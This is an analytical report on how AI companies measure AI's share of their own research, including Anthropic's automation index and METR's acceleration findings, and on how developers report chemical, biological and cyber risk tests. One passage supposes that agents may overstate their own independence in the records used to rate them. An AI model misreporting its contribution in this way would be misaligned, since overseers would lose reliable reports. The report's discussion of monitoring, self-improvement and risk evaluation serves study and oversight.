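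A single incident can also span several categories. Owen's participants described research as a loop within a loop, in which someone writing code for an experiment gets an unexpected result, forms a hypothesis about the cause and runs another experiment to test it. A classifier could label such a session as Build, Analyze, Decide or Run. Splitting the session into steps would be more accurate, but the company would then have to decide where each step begins.

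The list may be most immediately useful for interpreting benchmarks, because it shows which parts of the job a test leaves out. MirrorCode, the software-rebuilding benchmark that METR used, consists of 25 real programs, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A high score would be evidence that an AI can build software to a known target, but almost no evidence that it can decide what to build.

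Another benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This is mainly evidence about running experiments that someone else designed. Without a task list, a reader might mistake progress on both benchmarks for progress on research in general.

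### Subjective ratings

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and see much room for better methods, such as benchmarks inside companies. Their post gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed. They also rated work at frontier companies from outside and could not watch how staff use AI day to day.

Epoch AI has elsewhere defended subjective judgement of AI on realistic tasks, pointing out that safety testers also rate risk levels subjectively. One of its researchers tried to get AI agents to do three tasks that people had done at Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested six models on real work tasks in a later, larger exercise, dated 17 November 2026 in its *Publications*. None of the models, including the two at the top of its capability index, met its standard for employees.

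Judgements like these are based on finished work that a second person can inspect. The ratings in the June list are overall impressions of what current AI does for each task, so a second rater would have less to check. A developer that adopted the scale could keep a sample of the work behind each rating so that others can check it.

### Tasks that change or disappear

AI may also change which tasks exist. The paper's example is writing a memo that summarises an experiment's main findings. People need such memos, but AI systems might share results with one another in some other way. Nobody would then use AI to write the memo, so a literal-minded rater would have to give the task a 0, even though AI had made it unnecessary. A list could avoid this with a separate label for tasks that no longer exist.

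New tasks would appear at the same time, such as reviewing the work of hundreds of agents. In a comment on a Redwood Research post, a reader called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes the work a company does. This criticism is too harsh for a list of fixed tasks, since a company can still learn whether AI took over "monitoring runs" between two dates. But it is a fair objection to using the fraction to measure productivity, for the same reason that METR's invented website inflated its author's speed-up.

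Automating one task can also make another harder. Two of Owen's participants thought that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results. One argued that writing the code oneself, and noticing every decision in it, is part of doing good research on something new. If they are right, a company could raise its rating for writing experiment code while making its researchers worse at analysing results, and separate ratings for the two tasks would not show the connection.

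A footnote describes a more basic problem. Future AI systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, and a list based on current human work would "completely miss the action". For example, thousands of agents might try random changes and keep whatever improves a score, without forming anything a person would recognise as a hypothesis. The list would need new categories, and the old ratings could stay low while progress accelerated. This is a reason to track the overall pace of progress alongside the tasks. The list is no less useful while people still organise the work, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

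### Tasks that hold up the rest

The most important limit of counting automated tasks is that some tasks delay all the others. Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that a metric built on their list would be hard to interpret without knowing which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply.

Two companies could each report that AI fully automates 45 of 60 tasks, or 75%, and still differ in how much faster their projects could run. Suppose the tasks in a project are done one after another. If the remaining 15 tasks used to take 10% of a project's time at the first company, then by Amdahl's law its projects could run at most ten times as fast. If they used to take half the time at the second, its projects could run at most twice as fast.

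Weighting tasks by staff hours would separate these two companies, but it would give too little weight to planning and creating hypotheses. Six of Owen's participants said that these tasks are extremely important, yet their descriptions suggest that the tasks themselves take little time. A poor choice of topic can waste months of good engineering.

AI can also do a high share of the work when much of that work has little value. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code that is hardly worth having.

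Later evidence from Anthropic fits this concern. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Development can therefore speed up a lot while people still do the most important tasks. A simple count would not show how much faster the company could go if AI took over those tasks too.

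A list could include more of this information if it recorded each task's share of project time and which tasks cannot start until it is finished. Owen suggested screen recordings or similar methods for measuring researchers' time. Dependencies would be harder to record because they vary from project to project. How far research can proceed in parallel also matters. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called that question critical and overlooked, and announced a separate report on it.

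### Responses and revisions since June

Denain, Kwon and Ho invited corrections through a feedback form and said the obvious next steps were to add missing tasks, sharpen the descriptions and rate the list again as AI improves. In late November 2026, the ten newest entries on Epoch AI's publications page, which went back to 30 October, did not include a revised list. The public response so far has been more use than detailed criticism. OpenAI has sorted its agents' tokens by the list, and Anthropic adopted the scale within three months of the proposal.

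That early use makes the list harder to revise. If a second version splits "monitoring runs" into alerts and decisions, a company's new ratings will no longer be directly comparable to its old ones, and readers may mistake the change in the list for a change in AI. Companies could prevent this confusion by stating which version they used and, whenever the list changes, rating one period under both versions.

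## Anthropic's index of automated AI research

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported the first results from a company on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's prototype "R&D Automation Index" gives the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" (level 4), meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

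In June, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In January, CSET had described that evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The index is also voluntary, but Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic calls for more transparency as AI begins to build itself* quotes the company as saying that the public should know how close the world is to recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a model building its successor fully autonomously.

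The post also proposes measures of how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research.

### From work records to a percentage

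Anthropic started from existing records produced by its staff and agents, including messages in the workplace chat program Slack and other internal documents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July 2026, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Each task could then receive a level from 0 to 5, and the headline figure is the share of work at level 4.

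Campbell reports that Anthropic's chart begins in August 2025, more than a year before the post, so Anthropic presumably rated the earlier months from stored records. If it keeps those records, it can have the same model rate every month with the same instructions, and repeat the whole series when a better model becomes available. This is an advantage over Anthropic's *Economic Index*, where the company changed its classifier between two reports.

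The index uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale but apparently not its task list. Mint and TecnoAndroid both credit Epoch AI with the scale, and the 15,000 tasks came from Anthropic's own activity. OpenAI had instead sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's task list without rating each task on the scale. Because the first two companies to use Epoch AI's proposal adopted different parts of it, their results cannot be compared. OpenAI's chart breaks down its agents' work by kind of research but doesn't show how much people direct them. Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude leads, without that breakdown.

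A reader would draw different conclusions from the 26% if Claude led a quarter of the planning than if it led most of the routine coding and none of the planning. If Anthropic had sorted its 15,000 tasks by Epoch AI's list of about sixty, it would have had an average of 250 examples for each. With a random sample of that size, a share of 26% has a margin of error of between five and six percentage points, which is small enough to separate tasks that Claude often leads from those it rarely does. Some important tasks would have far fewer examples, because a company decides whether to scale up a training recipe much less often than it fixes a bug.

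Epoch AI compiled its list from outside, by brainstorming and reading the literature, so it may have missed work that Anthropic's staff do every day. A catalogue built from records of actual activity will probably cover more of the job. Anthropic could keep that coverage and still map its own tasks to Epoch AI's, with a category for any that do not fit.

### What the August figures show

Anthropic found that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and found none at level 5 ("autonomous"). This means between 64% and 74% was at level 3, where AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and less than 10% was at levels 0 to 2.

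Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, although that figure includes the work Claude leads. TecnoAndroid wrote that Claude does 26% of the work "in autonomia" (autonomously), even though it explained in the same article that a person keeps final control at level 4. Named levels can therefore still mislead readers who take the names in their everyday sense.

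The meaning of level 5 may also have changed. Epoch AI gives this level to a single task that AI does from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, requires an AI to identify a problem, determine the work required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, which is closer to a whole research project than to one task. An agent that watched training runs and repaired them without help could reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording, but might not under the stricter version, because a person had decided what the runs were for. If Anthropic's raters applied the stricter version, "none autonomous" is a weaker finding than it would be on Epoch AI's scale.

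A cut-off at level 4 also makes the index very sensitive to changes near that level and insensitive to changes elsewhere. Suppose nearly all of Anthropic's research was at level 3 in February. Moving a quarter of it up one level would raise the average by only 0.25 of a level, but would raise the index from almost nothing to about 25%. If a company instead moved half its work from level 1 to level 3, its researchers' daily work would change greatly, but the index would stay at zero.

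The average is no better as a headline figure, because nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4. Publishing the share at every level for every month would avoid this problem and let readers see whether the work that Claude led in August had been at level 3 in February or much lower.

### How weighting changes the result

"26% of the work" could mean 26% of tasks, staff hours or computing power. Mint, Ghaffary and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all repeat the percentage without saying which measure it uses. The choice of measure can matter more than any change in the models, as an invented example with three tasks shows.

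| Invented task | Level | Staff hours | Units of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run many small experiments to tune the training settings | 4 | 10 | 60 |
| Write code for a new data filter | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Decide which results to pursue | 2 | 60 | 10 |

AI leads only the first task. For the same company in the same week, the index is 33% if every task counts equally, 10% if tasks are weighted by staff hours, and 60% if they are weighted by computing power.

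Weighting tasks by staff hours shows how much of people's current work AI has taken over, but a task's weight shrinks as AI does more of it. Weighting by computing power shows who directs the company's scarcest resource, but a task's weight can grow as AI does more of it. If the agent in the example found it easy to run more experiments and used 180 units instead of 60, this index would rise from 60% to 82%, even with every task at the same level as before. Counting tasks equally avoids both effects, but the result depends on how the rater divides the work. If Claude recorded the tuning as five tasks instead of one, the equal count would rise from 33% to 71%.

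This last problem is harder to avoid when a model creates the list of tasks from records. The divisions in Epoch AI's list are at least public, so a critic can object that a task is too narrow. With 15,000 catalogued tasks, a reader needs to know the rule Claude used to separate one task from the next.

### Claude's ratings of Claude

Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges two difficulties with such measurements, that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries risk. The second is more serious here because the model doing the rating and the model doing the work belong to the same family. Claude might overrate work that resembles its own or miss a small human correction that changed the whole result.

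Sampling error is a minor concern by comparison. If the 15,000 tasks were a random sample and weighted equally, the margin of error on the 26% figure would be less than one percentage point. A consistent tendency to choose level 4 over level 3 could change the figure by much more, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

The low February figure is some evidence against constant leniency in Claude's ratings. Suppose half the work in February was at level 3 and Claude mistook one in ten of those tasks for level 4. The index would have been at least 5% that month, but Anthropic reports less than 1%. So if the same model rated both months by the same instructions, constant leniency of that size cannot explain the rise.

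Part of the apparent rise in Claude's independence could come from a bias that grew between the two months. As agents take on more work, they also write more of the messages and documents that the rater reads. An agent may describe its own contribution fully and mention only in passing that an engineer told it to abandon its first plan. Claude would then look more independent in the later records even if people had intervened just as often.

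In a separate study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort each session into one of nine kinds of work, then checked the labels against automatically recorded data. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. The index can't be checked as simply, because no log records whether a person "directed closely" or merely "supervised". But Anthropic could count how often a person intervened between the first request and the finished task. If tasks rated 4 had as many interventions as tasks rated 3, the ratings would be doubtful.

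People who know the projects and a model from another developer could each rate the same sample, with the people not seeing Claude's answers. Both would make some errors, and even human raters are likely to disagree about the boundary between levels 3 and 4. If they disagreed with Claude about as often in each direction, the total would still be roughly right, but errors mainly in one direction would make it too high or too low.

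### Unrecorded work and extra work

Any index built from records omits unrecorded work, such as a researcher's decision over lunch to change direction. An agent that carries out the new plan logs every step. The unrecorded work includes many of the decisions that set the direction of research, and because it is mostly human, omitting it raises AI's measured share. If 15% of all work were human and unrecorded, an AI share of 26% of recorded work would be about 22% of all work.

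AI's share can also rise when AI adds work. In a hypothetical example, a company does 1,000 tasks in February and AI leads five of them, or 0.5%. In August the company still does those tasks the same way, but agents also lead 340 small repairs that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 345 of 1,340 tasks, or 26%, without taking over any of the work people did in February. The more than 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026 were extra work of this kind.

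Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice between keeping a fixed basket of goods, which slowly stops resembling what people buy, and updating the basket, which loses some comparability. According to TecnoAndroid, Anthropic made a comparison with a basket of tasks from January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new tasks done by people. This addresses the worry that staff had moved to new kinds of work that an old basket would miss, making AI's share look too high, but it doesn't address the extra repairs in the example, because agents did those and repairing code was not a new kind of task.

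A second figure for the January basket alone would help separate the two effects. If Claude led 26% of the August tasks but only 12% of the January ones, more than half of the headline figure would come from a change in the mix of work. If both figures were close to 26%, Claude would have taken over work that people used to lead. The January basket should keep its original weights for this comparison, because weights updated to reflect the extra work could change the result.

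### Reasons to look fast or safe

Anthropic has incentives to report both higher and lower figures. The company was preparing for its stock-market debut, and investors may value signs that Claude can do skilled research. A high figure also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that AI is advancing so fast that the industry should slow down. But reporting even a little work at level 5 could alarm the public and bring demands for regulation. These pressures are strongest at the boundaries around level 4, where the definitions leave the most room for judgement, though they are not evidence that anyone altered a rating.

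Anthropic also warns in the post that it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI progress. The index therefore depends on company policy as well as what Claude can do. If Anthropic required an engineer to approve every step of an experiment, tasks would move from level 4 to level 3 even though the model had not changed. A lower figure could mean that people had taken back control, that Claude had become less useful, or that staff were recording their work differently.

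For the same reason, the index cannot replace a capability test. A company that develops a very capable model but restricts its internal use would have a low index, though the risk could be high if someone stole the model. The index also does not directly measure uplift.

### Why the index can rise faster than progress

Anthropic published the index in the same month that its card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose, generously, that the 26% is a share of the time research projects took before AI, that the tasks in a project are done one after another, and that the tasks Claude leads now take no time. If the rest of the work went at its old speed, projects would run 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, which is less than double.

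Doubling the company's pace would require speeding up the work that Claude does not lead. If Claude made the tasks it leads four times as fast, the other 74% of the work would have to go about 1.7 times as fast. Most of that 74% is at level 3, so the speed of close collaboration matters more for the overall pace than the headline figure does. The index does not measure the speed of this collaboration, and two tasks at level 3 can differ greatly in how much time AI saves.

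The calculation also assumes that faster work leads to better models, but a team may run many more experiments and learn little from most of them. Some improvements may take months to appear, because a research idea that Claude helped develop in August has to go through training and testing before it affects a finished model.

More recent evidence has narrowed the gap between the two findings. In November, METR concluded from internal data and interviews with researchers that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and gave a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

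The September result was also consistent with faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, that the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line estimated about 1.7, and that the estimate rose to about 1.9 once it included unreleased models. Even 1.5 is a large speed-up, but the twofold test shows no change until the pace has doubled, whereas the index rises with every task that reaches level 4.

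Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it already had. But AI may not account for the whole doubling in pace. If AI accounted for 70% of the increase and more computing power for the rest, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised an analysis in the coming weeks that would include where Anthropic stands against its policy.

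Like the index, METR's finding indicates that AI's role in Anthropic's research grew substantially during 2026. It does not confirm the 26% figure, because METR estimated how fast models improved. The same acceleration could occur with Claude leading a tenth of the tasks or half of them, depending on which tasks they were.

### Secrecy and detailed ratings

Outsiders can't check METR's evidence against the index either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers a "roadmap"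 for going faster.

This objection also applies to a detailed task vocabulary. Competitors can learn very little from a single figure of 26%. A table showing that Claude leads 70% of work on training data but only 5% of work on experiment design would help outside researchers far more, but competitors could also use it to decide where to use their own agents. It might be an acceptable compromise for Anthropic to publish shares for Epoch AI's six broad categories and give the ratings for individual tasks to outside evaluators.

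Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams', to monitor measures like the index. These evaluators could draw their own sample of tasks, examine the work behind each one, and publish how often they agreed with Claude's ratings. The agreement rate would reveal almost nothing about Anthropic's methods. Its value would depend on whether Anthropic could redact it, and METR's experience shows how much the right to redact can matter.

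### Later figures and other companies

Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measurements. According to Campbell, it believes that any frontier developer could reproduce the index, with third parties validating it. No second edition or equivalent from another company appears to have been published by late November. On 17 October, a month after the post, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the original result. It also reports that the investor Ben Horowitz saw four unmet conditions for models to build improved successors. His doubts concern a later stage than level 4, so they do not conflict with the 26% result.

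If another company copied the procedure, it would probably start from its own records, divide them into its own tasks and have its own model rate them. If OpenAI then reported 35%, its agents might lead more of the research than Claude does at Anthropic, its staff might write less down, or its model might give higher ratings for the same work. Both reports would use Epoch AI's level names, but the shared names would not help a reader tell which explanation was right.

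The companies could reduce the ambiguity without sharing confidential records. As with the chat classifiers, each could run its rating model on the same public material, such as the work logs of an open-source AI project, and publish the results alongside its index. They would also need to agree on weights and on whether level 5 refers to a single task or a whole project.

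## Task-level reporting of chemical, biological and cyber risk

Task ratings for AI research could help competitors, but ratings for work on weapons or cyberattacks could show attackers where a model is most useful. Developers therefore leave details out of their reports on such work, and readers have to judge whether the developer did so to protect the public or because the test was weak.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

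*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. Its three lead authors each revised an older checklist by a co-author, Luca Righetti, and merged their drafts. They then revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

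The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of misuse the test bears on; which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent; a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; how people or software graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; methods used to get the model's best performance |
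| Model performance | 3 | Scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusion on risk; evidence that would have changed it; expected progress; time for review before release; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so few tests have to meet all 28. A reviewer gives the report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and zero otherwise. For example, a report that gives only a score of 47% gets no points for uncertainty. It gets half a point if it adds a 95% confidence interval, and the full point if it also adds the number of test runs.

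The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer that leaves out human expert scores gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's original paper gives them. A developer may withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Reviewers can then score the report without seeing dangerous material, but readers have to trust the independent party.

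Government institutes want much of the same information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives takeaways from several countries' institutes on what to report, including the test's purpose and method, the model's configuration, and the uncertainty and limitations of the results.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports predated the standard and were among the most detailed then available. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three researchers settled the differences, in a few cases by majority vote. Before finishing, the researchers also invited the companies to object.

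Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. No report gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what concrete results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Each company's report fell well short of the best practice found across the three. For their best-documented tests, the Gemini report met at least the minimum on 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Opus 4 report on 11 of 23. The o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 for one test to 11 of 20 for another. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory problems by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.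 Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve their reports with little effort by copying one another.

A missing detail can change what a reader concludes from a test score. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress, probably because the easier format could not measure it.

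Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. For the virology test, however, they had to compare the model's score on the easier format with the experts' score on the harder one, which favours the model. They disclose the mismatch, but it shows how hard it is for outside researchers to add a missing human baseline.

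Reviewers of the same report can disagree about what it contains. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies and credited Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this field with "human, expert, and model performance baselines". Reed and colleagues found no human expert baseline in the chemical and biological results. The reviewers may have read different versions of the model card or understood "baseline" differently. STREAM's detailed criteria should reduce such disagreements, though Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

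Three reports from one spring can't show how developers report now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) contains several items that STREAM requires. Beam's developer ran every automated benchmark three times, at each model's highest available reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens per call. The developer rated Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risk and for loss of control.

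### Refusals and wrong answers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also separates refusals from wrong answers in three biological tests. A second AI model labels each response as a refusal or not, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The distinction matters because an attacker may find a way around a refusal.

Refusals complicated SecureBio's comparison of models when it assessed a new one before release. On two tests, the new model scored higher than all but two of the comparison models after correction for refusals. The two exceptions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so their corrected scores covered only the questions they answered.

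Suppose one model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 32% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are excluded. A second model that answers all 100 and gets 65 right ranks above the first by one method and below it by the other. Counting refusals as errors can make safeguards look like a lack of knowledge, while excluding them can overstate what the model knows if it refused the hardest questions. A developer should therefore report both scores and the number of refusals, and ideally also test a version of the model without safeguards.

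### Different tests under the same standard

STREAM standardises how developers describe a test but leaves the choice of tasks to them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet every criterion even if the tests are highly flawed. A developer could perfectly document a test of 20 school biology questions and earn full marks, though the report's sample question would at least show readers that the test was easy.

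Two good reports could also cover different dangers. The Future of Life Institute summarised what eight companies had disclosed about their tests by late 2025.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology only; separate tests for help to people with little expertise and for advanced research | Security puzzles, including 23 private ones; simulated networks of 25–50 computers |
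| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Mainly biology; questions on five stages of creating a biological threat; laboratory troubleshooting | Security puzzles; five simulated networks of light to medium difficulty |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry; open questions in biology and on radiological and nuclear risk | Puzzles at three levels of difficulty; eight challenges covering four skills |
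| xAI, Grok 4 | Knowledge tests in biology and chemistry | Knowledge test; tasks for an AI agent |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Expert-designed tests, with no details of scope or method | Automated attacks and the use of security flaws |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No tests described | No tests described |

If Anthropic and Google both called biological risk "low", they might have ruled out different kinds of help from their models. A complete STREAM report from each would show any difference but would not remove it.

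A December 2024 taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum supplies some of the missing vocabulary. It sorts biological evaluations by method and domain. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which people try to get harmful help from a model) and controlled studies of uplift. The domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and process automation. The last two domains separate a model's ability to explain a step from its ability to carry it out alone.

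The Forum names six stages within hazardous knowledge: Ideation, Design, Acquisition, Build, Release and Amplify. These stages are the closest thing to a task list in biological risk reporting. A developer could attach a method, a domain and a stage to each test it reports under STREAM. Readers could then see, for instance, that the developer had ten benchmarks for Build and nothing for Acquisition.

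These stages are far broader than Epoch AI's tasks. Build alone covers producing an agent, producing it in quantity and preparing it for use, which another author might count as three stages. OpenAI's tests use five stages from ideation to release, so a reader can't match its results to the Forum's six without a mapping between the two sets. The stages also lack a scale for how much AI contributes. "Helps with Design" could mean that a model repeats a textbook or that it solves a problem an expert couldn't.

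Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its chemical and biological tests by sensitivity into public tests, private tests of skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private tests of work that maps directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. Meta relates the tests to two outcomes: the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people. Unlike the Forum's stages, these outcomes specify the skill level of the people receiving uplift. Skill level matters because a model might help a novice a great deal at a stage where an expert needs no help.

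### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks test the model alone, but a person may be unable to turn a correct answer into laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how LLM assistance affects people's laboratory work, in what was then the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

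The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and current AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet only. Neither group received a laboratory protocol, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

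| Level of detail | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole core sequence | 4 of 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), against 5 of 76 without (6.6%); no significant difference |
| One task, cell culture | 68.8% succeeded with AI, against 55.3% without; just short of statistical significance |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | Success 1.42 times as likely with AI; 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Steps within four tasks | A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of 22 steps |

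A risk report could accurately cite this trial for either "no significant uplift" or "1.4-fold uplift". The interval around 1.42 includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean that AI made people less successful. The researchers' model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least somewhat. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

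The result for the whole sequence is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Counting completed steps gave more information because it distinguished participants who got most of the way from those who never started.

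The task-level results also suggest why help with one task did not lead to success overall. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. For cloning, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group. A single rating for "laboratory work" would have hidden this difference between the two tasks.

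A reader can't calculate the risk of the whole sequence by multiplying the uplift for each task. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would become about 2.9 times (1.42³) as likely. The study's estimate for the sequence was 1.32, again with an interval that included no effect. AI did not help equally with every task, and people who succeed at one task may be more likely to succeed at the next.

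Task results need to be read with caution because participants chose what to attempt and could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. The result for a later task therefore partly reflects performance on an earlier one. A report should give the number of people who reached each task as well as the number who completed it.

STREAM's first version applies to benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies such as this trial. McCaslin and colleagues note that an uplift study can examine a whole pathway or one step closely, but that doing both is difficult. The trial predates the models of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate for the most capable systems.

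Separate task ratings could also miss dangers that arise when systems work together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that tests of either alone would not reveal. An agent that passes results from one tool to the next does the part of the work that held up many of the trial's participants. A list of stages therefore needs at least one test spanning several of them, and the report needs to state which tools the model had.

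### Attack stages in cyber reports

Cybersecurity already has a widely used vocabulary for what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of behaviour seen in real intrusions. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, such as reconnaissance, gaining initial access, moving to other computers and stealing data. Security teams use these names to describe incidents and check which kinds of attack they can detect.

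ATT&CK shows that people can publish a detailed vocabulary of harmful acts and that defenders benefit from it. But it describes what attackers already do, so publishing it reveals less than publishing a list of what a new model makes possible. It also has no scale for rating AI's part in a technique.

Developers often group their cyber tests by something other than ATT&CK tactics. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's and OpenAI's puzzles are grouped by type of technical problem, such as web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering, and one type can occur at several stages of an attack. Google's tests cover four skills: reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Reconnaissance is also an ATT&CK tactic, but tool usage could belong to almost any tactic. The summary lists no company that arranged its test results by ATT&CK tactic.

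A developer could keep its puzzles and label each one with the ATT&CK tactics it involves. A security team could then see whether a model did well at the stages of an attack where the team's own defences were weak. But tests with the same label could still differ. For example, one company might test "initial access" on a single program with a known flaw and another on a defended network.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, test whether a model can link the stages of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 range divides one long attack into 32 steps, so an evaluator can report how many a model completed. This count shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would not, such as a rise from 5 steps to 20 when no model finishes the attack.

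The average number of steps a model completes does not show how often it finishes the whole attack. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with probability *p* and stops at its first failure. It finishes the attack with probability *p*³². If *p* is 95%, it completes about 15 steps on average and finishes 19% of the time. If *p* is 98%, it completes about 23 steps on average and finishes 52% of the time. A model that always stops after step 15 has almost the same average as the 95% model but never finishes.

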